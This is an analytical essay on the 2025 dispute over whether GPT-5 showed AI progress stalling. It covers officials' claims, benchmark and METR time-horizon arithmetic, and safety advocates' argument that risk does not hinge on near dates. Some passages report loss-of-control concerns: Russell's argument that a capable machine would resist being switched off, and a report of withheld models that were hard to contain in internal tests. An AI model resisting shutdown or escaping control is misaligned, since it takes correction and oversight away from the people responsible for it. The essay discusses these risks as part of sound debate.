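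Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had argued directly about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, was better evidence against an early takeoff than any comparison of rival chatbots. His point about specialisation also fits his argument poorly, because two of his examples were coding and maths, the skills an AI would most need to work on its successors.

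### Krishnan and "imminent AGI"

Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and promised to write about it separately. He posted this no later than 9 September, when Zvi (2025) quoted it in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*.

Krishnan's argument depends on the plateau claim. He was making a claim about when AI would develop, whereas Sacks had argued about how. Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable* presents Krishnan's remark as confirmation of a comment by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that most people in the administration thought self-improving AI and an intelligence explosion were "overblown and unlikely to happen". But someone can expect AGI within five years without an explosion, or an explosion in twenty years, so Krishnan's remark would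 not have confirmed Ball's even if it were true.

The claim that the warnings had been "proven wrong" is hard to defend, because the forecast dates had not arrived. At the end of August, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was still saying that very powerful AI could be buildable by the end of 2026. Zvi wrote that this date was much too early, but evidence from the summer of 2025 could only make the forecast less likely, not prove it wrong.

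Zvi allowed that Krishnan might have a point if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, since GPT-5 was some evidence of what OpenAI had ready. But he found the claim unsupportable for the next several years, the period that matters for policy, and GPT-5 was the only reason he had heard for it. He compared it to dismissing a 1906 warning of a great-power war because peace still held in 1911. The comparison makes a fair point about timing, but it is persuasive partly because readers know the war came, and plenty of other warnings that had not come true after five years never did.

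Zvi also cited Jason Calacanis, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks and had predicted that Amazon would replace all of its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030. Zvi thought the prediction absurd unless AGI arrived first, and wondered whether Sacks or Krishnan would say it had already been disproved. If they wouldn't, he argued, they could hardly be confident that AGI was far off.

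Even if AGI is distant, the warnings could still be right. Thane Ruthenis, a reader who replied to Zvi, had tried the latest models on mathematics and programming, found them worse than expected, and was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI. He still gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes in which they transform the world or wipe out humanity, for instance by automating enough AI research to produce something dangerous that lacked general intelligence.

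Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quotes Krishnan writing in December that "timelines keep expanding". That claim was easier to defend, because several forecasters had moved their dates back. But the later dates had not been proved wrong.

### Cowen's endorsement and the replies

The most prominent economist to side with Sacks was Tyler Cowen of George Mason University. He reprinted Sacks's post on the blog *Marginal Revolution* under the title "David Sacks is correct", and found the replies to it on X "rather unconvincing".

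Unlike the people who had concluded from the launch that AI was finished, Cowen was "quite pleased" with GPT-5, but he still thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian". In his view, AI could keep improving at a good pace without ever accelerating explosively. That view counts against the companies as much as their critics, because executives who promised abundance within a few years were relying on much the same acceleration. But nearly every account of the next few years, including the alarming ones, predicted a good model in 2025 without an explosion in progress, so GPT-5 is too little evidence to support Cowen's "quite the contrary".

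Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes the remark in an extract from an MIT Technology Review article based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Kokotajlo had some cause for irritation, since his scenario put the takeoff in 2027 and a White House official was declaring imminent AGI disproved with more than a year to go. But "dishonest" is a strong word for Sacks, who described one real forecast fairly and hedged his account of the present. The charge fits Krishnan's remark a little better, if only because he gave no argument, but overconfidence would explain even that remark.

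Others attacked Sacks's motives. Zvi accused him of repeating the talking points of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI and wanted to sell more of them to China. That accusation may matter for judging his advice on chip exports, but it has no bearing on whether five companies were closely matched.

Sacks moved on to other arguments. By November he was attributing Americans' dislike of AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). At Davos in January 2026, he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% of Americans. Unlike his August post, these arguments don't depend on what the models can do, and he could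 have made them even if a takeoff had begun that winter.

### Sacks's observations in December 2026

Sixteen months later, no company had pulled far ahead of the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered the strongest public models, so three companies were at the top, fewer than the five Sacks had counted.

His prediction about open models also held up well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December. With a free model that close, it is hard to argue that any public model had a runaway lead. American companies did less well in this market than Sacks had hoped. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

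The evidence on jobs is mixed. Lichtenberg had already contrasted Sacks's post with a report of a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them linked to AI and "technological updates". That is weak evidence because it relies on the reasons given for layoffs and combines AI with other technology. A more careful study a year later, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Its title, which begins *No Widespread Displacement*, is a fair description of the findings.

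Sacks was right that mass job loss had not arrived. His claim that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI better fits young people less well. A firm may decide not to hire a 23-year-old because its existing staff, with AI, can do without a beginner, even if they are no better at using AI than the 23-year-old.

Of Sacks's observations, the one based on the models then on sale has held up worst. In August 2025 it was reasonable to judge the race by released models, although Altman was already admitting that OpenAI had better ones it could not offer. By May 2026, Anthropic was letting only about 50 companies use Mythos, a model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry the government. The White House opposed extending access to 120 companies, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By then Sacks had left the czar's job for a seat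 on the president's council of science advisers. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that Krishnan announced in June that he was leaving too.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Brundage had been right that restricting releases would create gaps, but the gaps now extended to the models themselves. With two companies in that position, there is still a race rather than a single runaway leader. But outsiders cannot compare the two models, and rivals cannot easily copy what they have not seen. If the companies use such models to speed up their own research, a three-month lead could matter much more than it did when Sacks was writing.

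## The case that GPT-5 was misread

By the time Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved, several writers had been arguing for a month that people had misjudged GPT-5. Shakeel Hashim, who writes Transformer's weekly briefing, had at first called the model a "surprisingly incremental release". A day after the launch, in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, he decided he had been too hasty.

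Hashim accepted most of the complaints. GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on several coding tests, barely beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on another, and clearly lost to xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. But he did not count this as a slowdown, because OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-5's pre-training. Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model at OpenAI, confirmed that it had not. Brundage complained that many people judging GPT-5 wrongly assumed it had a much larger base model, the raw model that pre-training produces.

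GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had scaled up, was harder to defend. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford (2025) argued that it was too early to write off large models, because GPT-4.5 had never had the training that turns a model into a reasoning model, and outsiders could not know what a model of that size might do with it. He had hoped GPT-5 would show them, but OpenAI seemed to have built it on a smaller model, and he could not tell whether that was for speed or because the larger base didn't help.

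Epoch AI noted that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. So if the models had improved greatly, as GPT-5's defenders argued, most of the improvement had come from something other than more training compute.

### What people compared GPT-5 with

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, thought the people declaring AI progress over had made the same basic mistake. They compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had been compared with much older models. ChatGPT ran on technology that was already nearly a year behind when it appeared in late 2022, so GPT-4 showed the public several years of research at once. Afterwards, companies released models almost as soon as they had trained them, so the public saw each small step.

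Most of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already appeared in the reasoning models o1 and o3. METR's estimates at the time put GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes, o3's at 92 and GPT-5's at 137. The horizon doubled 4.8 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 4.2 of those doublings had happened by the time o3 came out in April 2025. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with o3 therefore saw only about half a doubling.

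Zvi collected similar judgements in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, thought that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Peter Gostev tried to compare the oldest GPT-4 he could still get with current models and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. It refused even to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Lovely pointed out that GPT-4 could handle about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and GPT-5 400,000, while the price of processing a million tokens had fallen from $37.50 to $3.44. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

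OpenAI could have avoided some of the confusion by giving the name GPT-5 to an earlier model. Transformer suggested o3, and Wildeford thought o1 was the closest to a real change of method since GPT-4.

Customers choosing a chatbot in August were right to compare GPT-5 with its competitors, but that comparison showed who was ahead and gave little evidence of how fast the field was moving. Some of the defenders' evidence reflected poorly on OpenAI. A chart that Zvi reprinted showed Anthropic improving steadily and Google making a breakthrough with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI seemed to be slowing down.

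Brundage added that the pace also depended on the kind of model. He argued that AI was improving steadily at any fixed price and speed, but that slower reasoning models were improving faster than quick ones, and the expensive systems that companies kept to themselves were improving fastest. Most people in August were using the quick, free models.

### When a test runs out of room

Alex Wilkins had written in New Scientist that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Lovely asked which ones, Wilkins warned that models released years apart are hard to compare and gave two examples, the knowledge test MMLU and the coding test HumanEval. GPT-4 had made large gains on both. GPT-5 added only a few points to GPT-4's 86% on MMLU and raised the HumanEval score from 67% to 93.4%.

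GPT-5 did gain fewer benchmark points than GPT-4, but there were fewer left to gain. GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU and reached 86%, so no later model could gain more than 14. When a benchmark is this saturated, even a perfect model would look like a small improvement. The slowdown disappears if we compare failure rates instead. On HumanEval, GPT-4 cut the failure rate from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five. Failure rates are not the uniquely correct scale either, but a slowdown that depends on the choice of scale is weak evidence that progress slowed.

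Lovely therefore looked for tests on which GPT-4 had scored well below the maximum. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems from open-source software projects. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8%, and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of hard maths problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024, and OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version.

The size of the SWE-bench gap is less certain than it looks, because scores depend partly on the software around the model, which controls what the model can see and how often it can try again. METR put the best models at 70 to 75% that same month, well above Lovely's figure for GPT-5. Even after a generous allowance for this, the gain is very large.

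Epoch AI tried to make the comparison more systematic. It measured how many percentage points GPT-4 gained over GPT-3 on tests widely cited between those two releases, then did the same for GPT-5 and GPT-4. Both gains were large. The method reflects how impressive each model looked at the time, but it favours large gains because Epoch preferred tests on which the older model had struggled. The results are good evidence that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4, but they don't reliably show whether the two leaps were equal.

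### The time-horizon arithmetic

Lovely compared all the generations using METR's time horizon because it suffers less from saturation. The figures were nine seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. He calculated increases of 3,230% from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 2,640% from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and wrote that this "suggests a relative slowdown". He noted that GPT-5 had arrived after a shorter gap, but didn't calculate what difference that made.

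It reverses the conclusion. If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ in T months, it doubles every

T ÷ log₂(h₂/h₁)

months. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 it grew by a factor of 33 in 34 months, which is 5.1 doublings, or one every 6.7 months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 it grew by a factor of 27 in 29 months, which is 4.8 doublings, or one every 6.1 months. So progress was slightly faster on the way to GPT-5. Had OpenAI waited the same 34 months and the pace held, the factor would have been about 48 and the horizon about four hours. Epoch AI's slightly different estimates, 36-fold and then 25-fold, give doublings every 6.6 and 6.2 months. A difference of half a month is far too small to call an acceleration, but nothing in these figures points to a slowdown.

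Wildeford's model had predicted a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, so the result was a little low but comfortably inside the range. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". They could both be right, because there were two trends. METR's long-run doubling time was about seven months, while Kwa and colleagues had found one of 143 days for models released in 2024. Starting from o3's 92 minutes in April, the long-run rate leads to about 2 hours 14 minutes by GPT-5's release date, which almost exactly matches GPT-5's result, and the faster rate leads to about 2 hours 39 minutes.

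That was evidence against the view that progress had stopped, and weaker evidence against the view that it would speed up sharply. The forum commenter tdko noted that at 80% reliability GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models, and took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve of *AI 2027*. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought reasoning models might improve extremely fast through 2025. Wildeford conceded that GPT-5 had not made the large jump this would have implied.

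### Half a quotation

Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) wrote in the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that GPT-5 "suggests progress is slowing". They quoted Brundage as saying it made sense that people would now focus on applications instead of "more abstract ideas like AGI". Brundage had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, so the quote made him sound like an insider losing interest in AGI.

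The Financial Times had left out the second half of Brundage's remark, in which he said that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly" and that what people could see was "very limited compared to what's coming". He posted the whole remark on X, and the newspaper then restored the second half. Lovely called the cut "egregious" and complained that the newspaper had not mentioned the change in a correction. Zvi gave it some credit for fixing the quotation but thought most readers would have seen the misleading version. Brundage explained that he had meant the opening sentence as diplomatic "throat clearing".

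Lovely suspected that the paper had settled on its story before finding the evidence. One shortened quotation is weak evidence of that, since editors often shorten quotations. But the sentence cut here was the one that contradicted the article, so readers missed a former insider's opinion on the question in the headline.

The article also quoted Altman as saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better". Altman had added that AI models were still improving rapidly, and Zvi took the two statements to mean that ordinary conversation had little room left for improvement. Existing models often answer simple questions well enough that a smarter model can only answer them faster or more cheaply. Users' own questions have become too easy to show the difference between models, much like the questions in a saturated benchmark.

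Zvi was less careful with Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and another of the paper's sources, who had found GPT-5 mid-tier across various tasks but fast and good value. Zvi replied that this must describe the routed version meant for ordinary users, but he offered no evidence. He responded more convincingly to Kapoor's broader point that AI companies were coming to see themselves as building infrastructure for products. OpenAI could sell a cheap product to hundreds of millions of people and still be trying to build AGI, and the sales would help pay for it.

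### The reverse DeepSeek moment

Zvi's title refers to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. Many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States, and technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value. Zvi considered R1 a good but ordinary model, well behind the best, that circumstances had made look better than it was. He argued that the same circumstances worked against GPT-5 in August.

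People thought R1 had cost only six million dollars, which made it look extremely efficient, while GPT-5 looked like a poor return because they assumed it had cost far more than it did. R1 came in a clean app that displayed the model's reasoning, and users overrated it partly because the style was new. GPT-5 launched with a broken router and missing features, and many people judged the whole family by its quick version. R1 also came out at an ideal time, whereas GPT-5 came right after a new Anthropic model, and o3 had already surprised people months earlier. Zvi thought supporters of open models had exaggerated the news both times.

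People called GPT-5 a failure even though, in Zvi's judgment, its reasoning and Pro versions were the best available in their classes. R1 had caused panic while it was behind the best models.

This explanation of the mood is convincing, and it matches the order in which the complaints appeared. It is weaker as evidence about progress, because anyone who dislikes a public reaction can list circumstances that might have distorted it. Zvi, for example, thought stock market investors were badly informed when they sold in January but "smart this time" when they barely reacted in August. That comparison helps only if there are already other grounds for thinking GPT-5 was on trend, and those have to come from the measurements.

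### Code that passes its tests

The measurements also had problems, and METR reported one of these problems five days after the launch. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had already solved each task and written automatic tests for the solution. The agent could not see those tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time.

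The researchers then read 15 of the submissions as a project's reviewer would, and found none that the project could have accepted unchanged. The four that had passed the automatic tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix code that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work had taken.

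This matters because the tasks used to measure the time horizon are also scored automatically. In METR's usual tests, the same model had a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take people about an hour. Its 38% score on slightly longer real tasks is consistent with that, but none of its code was usable straight away. METR cautioned against generalising too far because the sample was tiny, the agent software was basic, and both projects have unusually strict standards. The model was also two generations older than the Anthropic flagship that GPT-5 competed with, so the finding does not show how much of GPT-5's code a maintainer would have accepted.

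METR's estimates also depend heavily on whose time it counts. In an experiment on a handful of problems from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would correspond to about 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's time.

Neither problem necessarily affects the speed of progress. In an example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. If the trend continues, in about 4.8 years models will be able to do tasks that take a person a month. If every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, that date comes only 0.6 years later. If horizons take twice as long to double, it comes 4.8 years later. A constant exaggeration therefore matters much less to the plateau question than a change in the growth rate.

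But the exaggeration might not be constant. Companies increasingly train models on problems that a program can check, which are also the easiest problems to turn into a benchmark. Wildeford warned that formal tests would then measure the skills that were improving fastest. Kwa and colleagues had checked for this by comparing messy tasks with tidy ones. Models did worse on the messy tasks but improved at a similar rate on both. This is somewhat reassuring, but the newest models they tested dated from early 2025.

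### The data behind each horizon

The comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 rests on less data than its precise factors suggest. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR tested a substitute that OpenAI described as equivalent. The substitute failed every task that takes a person a minute or more, so its nine-second horizon comes from very short exercises, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR had few tasks that take people between about 15 seconds and four minutes, a range that includes GPT-3.5's 36-second horizon and ends just below GPT-4's five-minute horizon. Even on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

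METR's 95% range for GPT-4's time horizon was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and for GPT-5's it was 68 to 281 minutes. From the top of GPT-4's range to the bottom of GPT-5's, the horizon grew sevenfold, doubling every 11 months. From the bottom of GPT-4's range to the top of GPT-5's, it grew 112-fold, doubling every four months. The real uncertainty is narrower, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks pushes all the estimates in the same direction, but the difference between doubling times of 6.7 and 6.1 months is still well within it.

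A later revision shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured some of the models again (METR 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes and GPT-4's fell to 3.5, so the ratio between them rose from about 27 to 61 and the doubling time fell to less than five months. METR didn't measure GPT-3 again, so the two leaps can't be fully compared, but Lovely's slowdown disappears on these figures. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. One of the original paper's lead authors later acknowledged a colleague's worry that errors in the estimated times for long tasks could distort METR's picture of 2025.

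Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not represent equal progress. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that tasks become harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time people need. They found that difficulty barely rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell in that easy stretch, compared with about a quarter of those between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the like-for-like comparison probably overstates GPT-5's relative progress. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth itself.

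Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is much harsher. It calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people METR timed "exceedingly small" and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the economy. It is fair to warn against predicting the future of work from one chart. In August 2025, however, the defenders needed the chart to support a smaller claim, that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at the same set of tasks, and a 27-fold difference is too large for a biased sample to explain.

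### What OpenAI had asked people to expect

Some people who called GPT-5 a disappointment were not mistaken about AI. OpenAI had promised a PhD-level expert, and the model fell short of that, regardless of its time horizon. According to Transformer, Altman explained only after the launch that the company had mainly aimed for "real-world utility and mass accessibility/affordability".

Altman had once told Congress that releasing GPT-4 was good for safety because people and institutions "need time to update and adjust" to more capable AI. Transformer and Lovely both argued that, by that standard, the GPT-5 launch did harm because it taught people that AI was weaker than it was. Lovely blamed this misperception on OpenAI's naming, its secrecy about which model was answering, and Altman's overstatements. He also doubted that gradual release could work as a warning system. With competitors releasing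 better models nearly every month, each one would look minor beside the last, and he thought no launch would shock people as GPT-4 had until AI could automate AI research. Even then, he wrote, the company that got there would have a strong incentive to keep quiet.

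## The safety advocates' case that the risk does not depend on near dates

GPT-5's defenders answered the plateau claim by arguing that AI was still on its old trend. Many safety advocates instead accepted that AGI might be somewhat further off than they had thought, but denied that this changed the risk much.

Safety advocates gave their fullest account in December 2025, when MIT Technology Review published Garrison Lovely's interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Kokotajlo, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. In the introduction, which Obsolete reprinted, Lovely asked whether GPT-5's reception and the talk of an AI bubble had changed their minds.

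Most of the advocates said that their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Most also saw the disappointment over GPT-5 as a distraction and still wanted stronger regulation. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse, and others feared that Washington's reaction to one poor launch would endanger recent gains such as California's safety law, SB 53. Hinton was more cheerful. He said that people who are hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, now called the technology dangerous. He and Schmidt had recently explained the danger to Shanghai's party secretary, who Hinton said understood it.

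This mixture of relief and frustration is consistent, though Lovely called it a near contradiction. Extra years help only if governments use them, and the news that had lengthened the forecasts was also leading officials to relax. Lovely's interviewees had built careers on the danger, so their confidence is poor evidence that they were right. But most of them had moved their forecasts later, as their critics wanted, which counts against the charge that they ignore evidence.

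### Russell's asteroid and Toner's 30 years

Russell told Lovely that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence", a point he had been making for nearly a decade. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, answered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a survey of AI researchers in which 67.5% put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Russell himself had taken the survey and chosen "more than 25 years". They added that Bostrom had expressly declined to claim that "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and argued that Etzioni's logic would also have people ignore climate change.

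Three years later, Russell gave the argument its best-known form in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on both when a problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to act, because they could not know in advance how long the work would take.

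Probabilities make the argument more exact. Suppose that preparing takes L years, that AI arrives T years from now, and that a government is thinking of putting off the start by w years. The delay matters only if AI arrives after an immediate start would have finished and before a late one would:

cost of waiting = P(L < T < L + w)

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives about a one in five chance that AI powerful enough to take over the world will arrive within five years, and a median date of 2038, twelve years away. On those figures, if preparation takes five years, a government that starts now has about a 20% chance of being too late, and one that waits seven years has a 50% chance. If such AI were certain to arrive within two years, waiting would make no difference, since a five-year programme would be too late anyway. So for slow preparation, Russell's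 argument is weakest when AGI is imminent, and modestly longer timelines could make it stronger.

The asteroid comparison is imperfect because astronomers know what an asteroid is, whereas AI researchers in 2005 could not know what kind of machine they would have to control. Some early technical work was bound to address the wrong problems, which is a reason to delay part of it. This applies less to training people and founding institutions. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe, Russell's co-author, ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Hundreds of people now work in it, and governments compete to hire them. If Dafoe had waited until AGI looked close, most of them would not have been there.

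*“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025) describes an old debate between people who thought AGI might come within a couple of decades and wanted to prepare, and people who thought it would not and considered preparation a waste of time. By the time of Lovely's interviews, Toner saw most predictions falling between a few years and 20 years, so many people with "long" timelines now expected AGI about as soon as those with "short" timelines once had. Toner told Lovely that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be a huge deal and that many people should be working on it.

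Most prominent skeptics' forecasts fall within those 30 years. Ord's example of someone with a long timeline is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Even Marcus thought AGI might come in the next decade. Rebutting Toner's argument would require showing that AGI is very unlikely before the 2050s, and a disappointing chatbot is not enough evidence for that. However, Toner was asking for fairly little. The prospect of AGI in 25 years justifies a large research effort, but it doesn't by itself justify halting development today.

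Surveys suggest that many researchers do not think the danger from AI depends on AGI arriving soon. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. In the March 2025 survey that Wilkins cited, 76% doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. Different people answered the two surveys, but if both results held for a single group, at least a quarter of its members would both doubt that scaling leads to AGI and see at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe.

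### Which claims need a near date

The case for emergency measures depends most on near dates. A halt to training would do some harm immediately, so it makes sense only if there is a real chance that danger is close. That chance need not be large. Someone who thinks developers could reach dangerous capabilities without noticing might defend a halt at a 5% risk per year, but someone confident that AGI is 15 years away could not.

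The advice to drop slow projects also depends on AI arriving soon. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about these risks, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But Ord's forecast gives the book an 80% chance of being in time, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that projects that take five to ten years to have an effect would still be someone's best option about half the time. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* thought most people should still plan for early AI, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and early AI would be more dangerous. They disagreed about how to divide the work, but both thought the danger would remain if AI came late.

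Some of the movement's appeals for money and recruits also depend on dates. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, wrote that for about two decades the community around the forum LessWrong had frightened people into donating, alarming others, or taking up research. Valentine also heard people there say that saving for retirement was pointless. These are one member's impressions, but Valentine had belonged to the community since 2011. Charities can raise money for a problem 20 years away, as climate groups do, so only appeals based on this being the last chance to act depend on AGI being near.

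The central argument does not depend on when capable machines arrive. In Russell's version, people give a machine an objective but cannot specify everything they care about. A sufficiently capable machine will pursue the objective even when doing so harms whatever they left out. It will also resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off. One can dispute any of these steps, but how GPT-5 compared with o3 has little bearing on them.

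Yet the size of the risk does depend on when AGI arrives. If it takes 20 years, researchers have 20 years to learn how to control it, and developers have more time to correct their mistakes on weaker systems. Delay can also make things worse. Ord thinks that by 2035 American export controls may have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry, and that the people warning about AI may have lost their influence because years had passed without the effects they described.

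### What advocates had told the public

In books, essays and open letters, advocates had mostly separated their warnings about AI from predictions of when the danger would arrive. Bostrom, Dafoe and Russell did so explicitly. Neither the 2023 pause letter nor that year's short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI predicted when a catastrophe would happen.

Interviews and headlines mixed the argument about risk with predictions of near dates. Two weeks after the GPT-5 launch, Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Nate Soares, who leads the research institute Yudkowsky founded, had said "We've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Wong that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over" and that AI companies "still have no plan" to prevent it. The lack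 of a plan would be just as worrying if the two-year estimate were wrong by 20 years, but readers are more likely to remember the estimate. The headline of The Public's Radio's interview with Soares, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, also suggested a near date, and in the interview he again said time was running out.

Soares and Yudkowsky's book of September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a conditional claim in its title. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) nevertheless summarised the book and *AI 2027* together as saying that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. This is unfair to the book and to the scenario, which has only one catastrophic ending. But someone who had heard Soares say that time had run out could easily have summarised them the same way. When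 Sacks and Krishnan declared the warnings wrong, they were attacking a version of them that advocates had helped to spread.

Critics sometimes attributed near dates to warnings that gave none. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an October essay for a British campaign against AI's everyday harms, Jones (2026) complained that unimaginable risks had been "imminent" for years and had never arrived. Jones links this claim to a news report about the 2023 extinction statement, but that statement gives no date.

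### The worry about crying wolf

People inside the movement had feared this reaction since 2023, when the extinction statement brought sudden attention from governments. Some thought the attention had come too early, because if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and its ordinary harms but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would then look silly, and governments would stop listening just as the most dangerous period began. These advocates wanted the movement to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well be decades away. They also advised against making enemies of people who campaign on AI's present harms, since those people would probably appear to be right first.

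Others in the movement replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would remember the warnings as foolish. A more pessimistic answer was that impressive but seemingly harmless products would make the warnings look worse. The events of August 2025 fitted the pessimistic answer better. Officials dismissed the warnings after two years rather than five, while the models were still improving.

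At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose had already said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. One advocate looked for the false alarms behind this charge, including in earlier panics about trains, electricity and the Large Hadron Collider, and found no case in which leading experts had expected the technology to end the world. Nobody answered the advocate's request on Twitter for a specific, dated forecast of an AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong. This is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the advocate's followers were sympathetic. The advocate did find some badly judged proposals. One research group had classed models trained with more than a certain amount of compute as potential threats to humanity's existence, though publicly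 available models had already passed that level.

The advocate also pointed out that Hinton's 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years could not fail before 2043. That answers the literal charge of having named a date that has passed, but it does not win back the people Roose described, who stop listening after many alarms even if none was false. The advocate conceded that the charge would be fair if no AI capable of overpowering humanity had appeared within ten years.

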